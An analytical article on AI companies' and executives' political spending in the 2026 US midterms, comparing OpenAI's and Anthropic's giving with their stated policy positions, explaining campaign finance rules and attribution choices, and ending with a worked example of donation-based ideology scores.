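# What AI firms' political giving reveals about their real policy preferences

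## Political money in the United States and what it might reveal

Every two years US voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and private donors pay for most of the campaigning. In the November 2026 midterms, during Donald Trump's second term, a good deal of that money came from companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and from their founders, investors and employees. Political committees focused on AI policy spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the researcher Molly White reported in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donors' total contributions higher, at over $180 million by September.

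The same donors often testify, publish proposals and give interviews about AI policy, and most say they favour some kind of regulation. A firm's stated position is what it or its leaders publicly say they want from AI policy, with a date and a speaker attached. Donations are also evidence of what firms and their leaders want, and they do not always seem to match the stated positions.

### Revealed preference and its limits

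Economists use the term revealed preference for a preference that an observer infers from a costly choice rather than from what someone says. If a buyer chooses one of two things that cost the same, the observer concludes that the buyer valued it at least as highly as the other, without having to trust the buyer's word.

Political donations look well suited to this method. A chief executive can tell a Senate committee that AI needs sensible rules, then tell investors that rules must not slow the company down, and neither sentence costs anything. A gift of $25 million is gone once the donor has made it. It also has to go somewhere. Almost any politician can applaud "responsible innovation", but a contested race has winners and losers, and a donor who funds one candidate works against the others. (Some donors fund both sides, which is a puzzle of its own.)

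How much a donor gives up by making a political gift depends on the donor. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI developers, are each valued at close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Anthropic's $40 million in political gifts is about 0.004 percent of that. Such small proportions are normal for big business. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, added up campaign gifts, lobbying, politically motivated charity and other channels for the large US companies in the S&P 500 index, and found that the total averaged about 0.05 percent of revenue in 2015-2016. A company can spend that little without being confident that it will help. But giving can also cause trouble at work. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million jointly with his wife, Anna, and later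 told his staff that he felt terrible about the distraction it had caused them. For a donor that rich, trouble with colleagues may well matter more than the money.

A harder problem is that one gift can serve several purposes, and the record of it doesn't show which the donor had in mind. A donor to a political committee may want to secure a particular AI law, get access to whoever wins, gain an advantage over a commercial rival, or frighten people. White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, that one new member of Congress would hardly change AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on it.

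Gifts that executives make in their own names are just as mixed. Bombardini and Trebbi cite Teso (2025), who found that contributions from directors and executives to a member of Congress rise by 11 percent when that member joins a committee relevant to their company's business. The increase presumably reflects the company's interests rather than a change in the donors' convictions.

A lack of donations is ambiguous too. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a credible threat to fund an opponent can be enough to make a politician comply. The company then donates nothing, and an observer who looks only at donations would conclude that it did not care.

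### The legal routes

How much a gift can reveal also depends on how it was given, because the methods differ in who may use them and how much outsiders can see. Federal law limits hard money, which is money given directly to a candidate's campaign. The Tillman Act of 1907 forbids corporations to contribute to federal candidates at all, so a company that wants to support candidates in its own name sponsors a political action committee, or corporate PAC, which collects voluntary gifts from employees and passes them on.

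Super PACs are newer, having emerged from court rulings in 2010 that began with the Supreme Court's decision in Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, so its advertising for or against a candidate counts as independent expenditure. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may engage in politics and generally does not have to name its donors. An inaugural fund pays for the festivities when a president takes office.

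The caps in the table come from *Contribution limits* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules. The list of permitted super PAC donors is based on the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

| Route | Who may give | How much (2025-2026) | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a candidate | Individuals, not corporations | $3,500 per election | Name, occupation and employer, once a donor's gifts pass $200 |
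| Corporate PAC | Mainly employees and shareholders | $5,000 a year into the PAC; normally up to $5,000 per election from the PAC to a candidate | Donors above $200, and every candidate who received money |
| Super PAC | Individuals, corporations, unions, other committees; not foreign nationals or federal contractors | No limit | Donors and spending, though a donor may be a group with unnamed funders |
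| 501(c)(4) group | Individuals, corporations, other groups | No limit | Generally no donor names |
| Inaugural fund | Individuals and corporations, not foreign nationals | No limit | Donors of $200 or more, in a report after the inauguration |

Contribution limits apply separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 over a normal campaign. Giving that much to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts would cost about $3 million. The Brockmans gave eight times as much in one gift. Donors who give that much have to use super PACs and nonprofits, whatever they might prefer, so an investigator who looked only at hard money would miss nearly all of their giving.

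Corporate PACs handle far smaller sums, but a company that supports specific candidates usually does so through one. Anthropic formed its own, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that it would give to candidates of both parties.

The ban on political contributions by federal contractors applies to AI companies that sell to the government, but they can get around it. Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts, gave $100,000 to a super PAC through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

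Donations to inaugural funds differ from other political giving because they arrive after the election and so cannot help elect anyone. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, says AI companies joined many other corporate donors in giving to Trump's fund after the 2024 election, and regards the gifts as a bid for favour. A donor might also call them a civic courtesy. Either way, they are weak evidence of which candidates or laws the donor prefers.

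The table excludes lobbying, the paid effort to persuade officials directly, so a company with no election spending may still be working hard to influence a bill. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the reform group Issue One cited in the NPR report.

### The two main networks

Most of the AI money in federal races has passed through two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. In its launch statement, published in full in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the upper hand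 in AI. The two strategists in charge are Zac Moffatt, who has worked for Republicans, and Josh Vlasto, who has worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The network also has a super PAC for each party's candidates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It later added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. Its 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements.

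White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, lists the known donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. The Brockmans together gave $25 million, and the next largest listed donor, the investor Ron Conway, gave $500,000. Axios reported in April, in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), that the network had announced a total of more than $140 million, well above what its super PACs have disclosed. The network is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a huge reserve of cash, then punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and rewarding actual or potential allies in both parties.

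Public First appeared a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It seeks stronger safeguards on AI and more openness from AI developers. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It has a 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action, at the top and three super PACs below it: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic candidates, Defending Our Values for Republican ones, and one called simply Public First that works with both. The main known backer is Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and the same again in July. When it made the second gift, Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence the election of any candidate.

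Others have to fund Public First's election work, and some of them work at Anthropic. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists six people there who together gave the super PACs about $3.15 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's gift was then about a quarter of that total, and the group has not named most of the other donors.

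Meta also runs its own super PACs. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports $45 million for one and $65 million for another pair, one for each party. Smaller committees on the safety side, such as the Guardrails Alliance, became active in 2026.

The leading donors to both networks have a financial stake in AI companies, so it would be a mistake to treat one network as speaking for business and the other for the public. Critics of Anthropic argue that the rules it supports would benefit its own business. Anthropic (2026) anticipated this criticism when announcing the first gift, saying that good policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Leading the Future's backers say their aim is economic growth and American leadership, and they too would gain if their side won.

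### The dispute over state laws

The networks disagree largely about who should write the rules. Congress was slow to legislate on the safety of advanced AI, so state legislatures moved first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also requires AI companies to report incidents and publish information about their safeguards. One of its sponsors, state assemblyman Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and the two networks spent more on that race than on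 any other.

A federal law can override state laws like these, which is called preemption. Supporters argue that an AI model is the same product in every state, and that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might contradict each other. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Opponents argue that only states have passed such laws, so overriding them without a federal replacement would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

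Much therefore depends on what a preemption law would put in place of the state rules, and the 2026 proposals differed considerably. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". One safety group thought the draft did far too little. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws but went further in regulating AI firms, imposing a legal duty of care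 on them and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

In February, Anthropic said it opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards." Leading the Future also says it wants national standards and safeguards. Both camps therefore say they support a federal framework, but a company can say this without revealing which of these bills it would accept. Public First accuses its rival of using the phrase to hide its opposition to regulation itself. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, likewise write that Leading the Future has backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard. Public statements alone are not enough to settle that charge or the one Anthropic's critics make.

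### Four questions, in order

An account of OpenAI's political giving depends on whose donations it counts. Brockman, the company's president, said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has written that no outside political group speaks for it. Some of the company's staff announced in July that they were jointly giving over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the network Brockman had funded.

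Next, the investigator has to work out which side the money is on by looking up what each candidate has said about AI and how they have voted on it. Party labels are little help, because both networks support Republicans and Democrats. The name of the committee that paid for the advertisements is not a reliable guide to a candidate's views either. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future spent $200,000 in support of Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

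The motive for a donation can also be unclear, because a donor may support a candidate who shares their views or one who is certain to win and will soon have a vote on a bill. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which fits the second motive better, though it may have wanted to keep reliable allies happy.

It makes sense to compare a company's donations with its stated positions only after that. If a company says it opposes preemption without stronger federal safeguards, its money should tend to go to candidates who would vote that way. Gifts to candidates who want preemption without those safeguards would be evidence against the company's claim, and gifts to candidates with no known view on AI would not be evidence either way.

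## Collecting the records and deciding whose money counts as the firm's

Most of the evidence is in the FEC's public database, where committees that take part in federal elections file regular reports. The parts that matter most are Schedule A, which lists the money a committee received, Schedule B, which lists what it paid out, and Schedule E, which lists its independent expenditures. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes software that collects new filings every six hours, groups donors by employer and replaces reports that committees have since amended. Someone investigating one company can do the same by hand.

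### Building the file

A search by employer finds junior staff whose names nobody would think to look up. The results need some tidying, because donors write their employer's name in different ways, and they leave out anyone who doesn't work at the company. Transformer's *OpenAI* counts $12.6 million in gifts from people at the company, of which $12.5 million is a single gift from Greg Brockman to Leading the Future. It omits a gift of the same size from his wife, Anna Brockman. It also omits the couple's gifts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, presumably because the tracker follows only selected recipients. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that went through filings from January 2025 to June 2026, found that the Brockmans had given the two groups a combined $50 million. The investigator therefore also has to search by name for founders, executives and their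 spouses, across every kind of recipient.

The combined results will contain duplicate donors. Transformer's *Anthropic* lists the researcher Daniel Ziegler as two donors to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Alex Bores. One entry, with his first and last names reversed, shows $550,000, and the other shows $240,000. These are separate gifts, so the total of $790,000 is correct, but a count of donors would be one too high.

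Other duplicates inflate the dollar totals. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog sent to the FEC in May, lists Marc Andreessen ($25 million), Ben Horowitz ($25 million) and their firm ($50 million) among Leading the Future's donors. With the Brockmans' $25 million, that makes $125 million. But Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026) puts the super PAC's reported receipts at only $75.8 million by the end of June. The figures fit if the founders' $50 million and the firm's $50 million are the same money. Federal reports can list a partnership's gift and also note each partner's share of it, so adding up every line counts the gift twice.

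Transfers between committees create the same risk. By late April, Leading the Future's main super PAC had reported no election advertising, but it had sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, which bought the ads. Adding up the receipts of all three would count that $20 million twice. To measure what donors gave, the investigator should count money only where it enters the network from outside. That includes the Brockmans' gifts to the main super PAC, $500,000 that Ron Conway gave directly to Think Big, and $250,000 that American Mission received from a company that apparently belongs to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software firm Palantir. Election spending is a separate total, which comes from Schedule E.

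Federal records also omit most of the money in state races. American Mission Florida, a state committee, has supported Byron Donalds for governor with money that came entirely from Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center found the committee's accounts in Florida's own campaign finance database. Molly White's tracking project, Tech Influence Watch, omits state races because every state runs its own system and reconciling fifty of them is too much work for the project, according to its *About* page. A researcher studying a single company can feasibly search the few states where AI bills or governors' races have attracted money, and list the states searched.

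Every company needs the same cut-off date. Anthropic employees had given Bores's campaign $186,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, and $254,000 by June, according to Mission Local, so one company's March figure can't be meaningfully compared with another's June figure. A sensible cut-off for the 2026 midterms is 23 November, the last day covered by committees' post-election reports. The year-end reports are not due until 31 January. An earlier cut-off would miss a lot of spending. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows payments of $170.7 million between 15 October and 23 November, more than a third of its total for the year.

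Some committees take advantage of the delay in reporting. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* gives the example of Lead Left PAC, which spent over $2.4 million on ads aimed at Democratic primaries and timed its activity so that its donors would be disclosed only after the voting. An investigator who checks the records before that disclosure will find the spending but not the donors.

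The records should include only money that has been received. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the Brockmans promised Leading the Future $50 million but stopped after giving $25 million. The Revolving Door Project, which follows business figures with ties to the administration, lists Greg Brockman as having donated at least $50 million to the super PAC, but the Brockmans gave $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. combined. KION, a California television station, carried a report that Brockman and OpenAI's investors had together donated more than $100 million to Leading the Future, which is more than it had received from all donors by the end of June.

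### Errors in the records

The $200 threshold for naming donors has little effect on dollar totals, but it matters for counts of donors. An engineer who gives a candidate $50 may not appear in the records, while a colleague who gives $7,000 does. Findings about which candidates "OpenAI's staff" support therefore describe the staff who give substantial sums.

Donors report their own employers, and some of the entries are wrong or out of date. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from a person who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Its count for OpenAI's staff was a little over $300,000, so this one error made up nearly 6 percent of the total. In a comparison of the two companies, the error counts twice because it raises OpenAI's total and lowers Anthropic's. Checking every large donor's employer against a company page or professional profile is worthwhile, but doing so for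 small donors would rarely change the result.

Trackers built on these records can also mislead. Transformer's page on OpenAI lists $12.6 million as "employee donations to federal candidates", although nearly all of it went to a super PAC, which cannot give to candidates. It is safer to use trackers to find gifts and then check the original filing for any gift that affects the conclusion.

### Five attribution rules

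Even with complete records, the amount OpenAI has given depends on the attribution rule, the investigator's rule for whose donations count as evidence about the firm. White's project puts total political contributions by 18 AI companies at $199 million, and Tech Influence Watch's *Companies* attributes 25 percent of that, about $50 million, to OpenAI. OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. The two figures do not conflict, because White includes gifts by executives, senior employees and major investors that appear connected to their role in the industry. The Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. come to $50 million. Under a rule that counts only the company's own money, the same records give a total of zero.

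The table shows roughly what each group of donors adds. The rows are not running totals.

| Whose money | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company treasury | $0 | $40 million, none of it for elections |
| Founders and executives | $25 million, nearly all from Greg Brockman | $1 million, nearly all from Dario Amodei |
| Spouses | $25 million from Anna Brockman | Unknown, because employer searches miss spouses |
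| Investors | $94 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its people, in Tech Influence Watch's count | $174 million to Democrats from "backers", in the Washington Examiner's headline |
| Other staff | About $0.6 million | About $4.3 million |

The main advantage of counting only money from the company treasury is certainty, because someone with authority over that money approved the gift and the company cannot disown it later. This rule also covers a corporate PAC's gifts to candidates, since the company sponsors the PAC even though employees supply the money. Employees' gifts to the PAC should then stay out of the staff total so the same dollars aren't counted twice. But the bans on corporate gifts to candidates and on any gifts by federal contractors push political money out of the treasury. A founder who wants to affect an election on the company's behalf will probably give personally, and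 this rule would miss that gift.

**Founders and executives** decide what the company lobbies for, and Teso's finding that their gifts follow legislators onto relevant committees suggests that many of them give with the business in mind. Bruce Freed, whose Center for Political Accountability campaigns for companies to disclose their political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the reputational effects when an executive's giving overlaps with the company's business. But executives also have political views unrelated to their employer. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. is much weaker evidence about AI policy than their gift to Leading the Future, which focuses entirely on AI policy. Executives can also disagree with each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who introduced a bill to regulate AI development, but that gift barely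 changes a dollar total that includes Brockman's.

Excluding spouses' gifts would leave out Anna Brockman's half of the largest political commitment by anyone at OpenAI, even though she and her husband made the pledge to Leading the Future together. The exclusion would also be easy to evade. But spouses often disagree about politics, so counting all their gifts would attribute some people's choices to their partners. A fair compromise is to count a spouse's gift when the couple has described it as joint, or when it matches the executive's gift in recipient, size and date.

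**Investors.** Investors' political gifts are better evidence of their own preferences than of the AI company's. An investor in OpenAI gains if OpenAI does and may have influence over it, but large investors own stakes in many companies and have other interests. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, also has extensive cryptocurrency holdings and has spent heavily on crypto politics. If its giving were counted as OpenAI's, along with the Brockmans', OpenAI would account for 72 percent of White's $199 million. White instead counts Andreessen Horowitz as a separate company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* associates Anthropic with more than four times what the company itself gave, and general support for a party may have little to do with AI.

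Employees know the technology, and no manager can order them to donate. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that AI researchers have unusual freedom to oppose their employers because they are so hard to replace. Their gifts are therefore much better evidence of their own beliefs than of what the company wants. Anthropic has said that its employees donate as private citizens, and OpenAI has said much the same. OpenAI's staff and its president gave to opposing sides, and a single total for the company would hide that split.

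No single rule is right for every purpose. The best practice is to keep the groups in separate columns and rely mainly on gifts from the treasury and from executives who help set policy, including matching gifts from their spouses. Investigators should choose their rule before anyone looks at which side the money supports. Otherwise they may be tempted to count executives' gifts at a company they distrust but only the treasury's at a company they like.

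### OpenAI and Leading the Future

*Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) is OpenAI's fullest account of its political giving, published on 1 June. OpenAI said that it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it had no employee-funded PAC, and that it would be open about any change. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it did not direct the network's activities or have "visibility into their operations".

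At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees had pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed the statement for staff on 1 June. Some were pleased with it, and one researcher said they could now show it to congressional staff.

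The statement does not mention Lehane's own part in creating the network. He was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future, its two partisan super PACs and its nonprofit, Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Josh Vlasto as one of the network's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. An OpenAI spokesperson said Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and has no current involvement. Lehane told Wired that he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

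None of this strictly contradicts the June statement, which is about what OpenAI does now. The company's failure to deny the Vlasto story proves little, since companies decline to discuss rumours for many reasons. But an OpenAI spokesperson confirms that Lehane, its head of global affairs, was consulted when the super PAC was being planned, and Lehane confirms that he gave Brockman, its president, some advice about political donations. Both facts are relevant to whether Brockman's gift was purely personal, and the June statement omits them.

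Accounts conflict more directly over whether OpenAI gave money. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted Transformer that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who was responsible for what, Leamer said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt. A spokesperson for Leading the Future responded that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

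Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so Brockman's money could have reached it indirectly. In that case, all the statements about who gave what would be true, but the statements about who decides would still conflict. OpenAI's denial holds up as far as anyone can check. The company is not among the super PAC donors that Campaign Legal Center lists, but Build American AI does not publish its donors.

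Transformer also notes that the network's positions have shifted along with OpenAI's. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, once it had passed. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against the act's sponsor, Bores. An industry group that Andreessen Horowitz backs had opposed both measures. The pattern could mean that OpenAI influences the network, but it could equally mean that both OpenAI and the network were responding to voters' growing hostility to the AI industry, or that the network was trying to keep a major donor.

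Yildirim reports that Brockman wrote to staff in June that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had no plans to give more. This shows that other people attributed the gift to OpenAI, but not that OpenAI approved it. On the available evidence, OpenAI's treasury total should stay at zero. The Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future belongs in the column for executives and spouses, as evidence of what a very senior leader was willing to support until it became a problem at work.

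### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic gave its own money, but on terms that keep it out of elections. In the spring of 2026, a company spokesperson told Transformer that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its $20 million February gift to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). Until then, most observers had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertising. Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer itself had all written on that assumption, and neither Anthropic nor the group had corrected them. When Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, it announced the restriction at the outset and said it covered state and local races too.

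The obvious explanation for the restriction is that Anthropic wants to educate the public and prefers to stay out of campaigns. It may also have had a legal reason. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. If Anthropic could make the gift only by restricting it, the restriction is not evidence of whether the company would have liked to fund campaigns.

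The gifts show that Anthropic is willing to pay a large sum to make AI safeguards a bigger public issue. They are weaker evidence that it wants particular candidates to win, though promoting an issue can be hard to separate from supporting a candidate. Public First Action declared in an advertisement that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may well count as education, but a politician would still welcome it.

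Restricted money can also help a group's election work indirectly. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on education, Anthropic's gift could cover that spending and free the other donors' money for campaigns. If the group had planned no such spending, the gift would have paid for more education. An investigator would need the group's budget from before the gift to find out which happened, and that budget is not public.

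Under tax law, a 501(c)(4) group may not have election work as its primary activity, and lawyers have usually taken this to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, its limit on election spending would be just under $40 million. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have $60 million and a limit of just under $30 million. So every two dollars that Anthropic gives for education also allow the group to spend up to one more dollar of other donors' money on elections, if it has that money. Transformer suggests that the group may have to stay well below the limit.

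The mistaken press reports may also have helped the group. Transformer argues that Anthropic's apparent backing made Public First Action look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, which could attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted to support regulation. The gift therefore probably had some influence on the election before outsiders knew about the restriction, though this doesn't show that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone.

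In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns. That sum counts as executive giving, as does the money from OpenAI's president, Brockman. Neither company has given treasury money for elections.

### Unnamed donors and unnamed vendors

Other donors, most of them anonymous, have supplied Public First's election money. By the spring of 2026, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer points out that none of that could have been Anthropic's money, so it came from people or companies that the group declined to name. Leading the Future was more open, because its super PACs named their donors. But its nonprofit, Build American AI, keeps its donors secret, and ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption with the main super PAC.

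Money from undisclosed donors belongs in a separate column, not attributed to any company. Public First's known supporters include many Anthropic employees, but inferring that some of its undisclosed supporters work there too is speculation, and the same reasoning would attribute Build American AI's money to OpenAI.

Leading the Future has kept a different kind of information out of its reports. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025. They list mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, have no websites and appear to have no clients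 outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them, including, in Think Big's case, polling, research, television advertising, direct mail and text messages.

The arrangement conceals who did the work but not donors' names. On 5 May Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate, arguing that the two companies were shells and that the super PACs had to name the real vendors (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

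The law is less clear than the watchdog's language suggests. A committee must report everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but in 1983 the FEC decided that it need not list a vendor's own subcontractors. That decision concerned a vendor that was separate from the committee, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail all three tests. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, particularly the shared formation date and the lack of other clients. However, in a similar case in 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss, reasoning that a committee must name subcontractors only if the vendor is a mere conduit for the money. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. In late October, the FEC had too few members to act on the complaint.

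Vendor names help investigators check claims of independence, because a firm that worked for both a company and a super PAC might connect them in a way that donor records cannot. In an older case, the FEC found that Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate, had paid a phone-bank company through another vendor because the company had links to the white supremacist David Duke. Campaign Legal Center suggests that consultants here may simply not want people to know they work for an unpopular industry, or for a network that supports both parties.

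Several proposed reforms would fill some of these gaps. The DISCLOSE Act would require any group that spends money on federal campaigns to name its major donors, and the Honest Ads Act would extend campaign finance rules to online political ads. The Brennan Center, which supports both, notes that similar measures have passed the House several times. It also notes that the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one in Citizens United, the case that led to super PACs, so the obstacle is political rather than constitutional. Campaign Legal Center has been asking the FEC since 2021 to make committees report more of their subcontractors. In its September report on the AI industry, it goes further and calls for an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

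A donor disclosure law would probably reveal who paid for Public First's super PACs, and a stricter vendor rule would reveal who made Leading the Future's advertisements. Neither would settle whether Brockman's $25 million is evidence of OpenAI's policy preferences, because his name, his job and the amount are already public and the dispute is over how to interpret them.

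## Estimating a donor's ideology from contributions

The share of a donor's money that went to each party gives a rough idea of their politics, but it doesn't distinguish among Democrats or among Republicans. Political scientists usually estimate an ideal point, which is the position on a scale, typically left to right, that best accounts for someone's choices. These may be votes in Congress, survey answers or, in this case, donations.

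The best-known ideal points based on donations are CFscores (campaign finance scores), developed by the Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica. In *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace* (2014), Bonica estimated them from over 100 million contribution records in state and federal elections. He publishes the records and scores as the Database on Ideology, Money in Politics, and Elections (DIME). Liberals have negative scores and conservatives positive ones. Candidates raise money whether or not they have held office, so the scores also cover challengers and losers who have never voted in a legislature.

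### The spatial assumption

The method assumes that donors prefer candidates whose views are close to their own. If political views lie along a line, a donor at -0.8 should give more readily to a candidate at -0.7 than to one at +0.2. A gift is therefore evidence of both people's positions, because they are probably close together.

Surveys give some support to the idea that donors choose candidates who share their views. *Representativeness and Motivations of the Contemporary Donorate* (Hill and Huber, 2017) describes Michael Barber's survey of people who had donated to 22 senators seeking re-election in 2012. These donors tended to rate the candidates' positions as an important reason for giving, especially if their own views were far from the centre. The paper also describes a study by Barber and two colleagues, which found that donors favoured Senate candidates who were close to them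 in ideology or connected to their line of work.

Hill and Huber studied why some people donate and others don't. They found that people gave more often when they thought they had a lot to lose if the other party won, but not when they felt closer to their own party. This complicates the assumption that donors give to recipients whose views are close to their own, because some may give to help defeat an opponent.

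### Building the scores

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for every donor, a column for every candidate, and the amount of each gift in the cells. A tiny version might look like this:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 1 | $2,000 | | |
| Donor 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | |
| Donor 3 | | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Donor 4 | | | $2,000 |

Each candidate starts with a provisional score. Almost any values will do, but it is convenient to base them on party. Suppose A is a Democrat and starts at -1, while B and C are Republicans and start at +1.

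Each donor then gets the average score of the candidates they gave to, weighted by money. If wᵢⱼ is the amount that donor i gave to candidate j, and δⱼ is the candidate's score, the donor's score θᵢ is:

θᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼδⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The four donors come out at -1, 0, +1 and +1. The next step runs the same calculation in the other direction, giving each candidate the money-weighted average score of their donors:

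δⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼθᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

Candidate A is now at -0.67, B at +0.5 and C at +1. B has moved away from C, a fellow Republican, because B shares a donor with the Democrat.

Averaging pulls scores towards each other, and after enough rounds everyone would end up with the same score. To prevent this, the method rescales the scores after each round by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It repeats the averaging and rescaling until the scores stop changing. In this example, B is 70 percent of the way from A to C after one round, 58 percent after two, and eventually settles exactly halfway.

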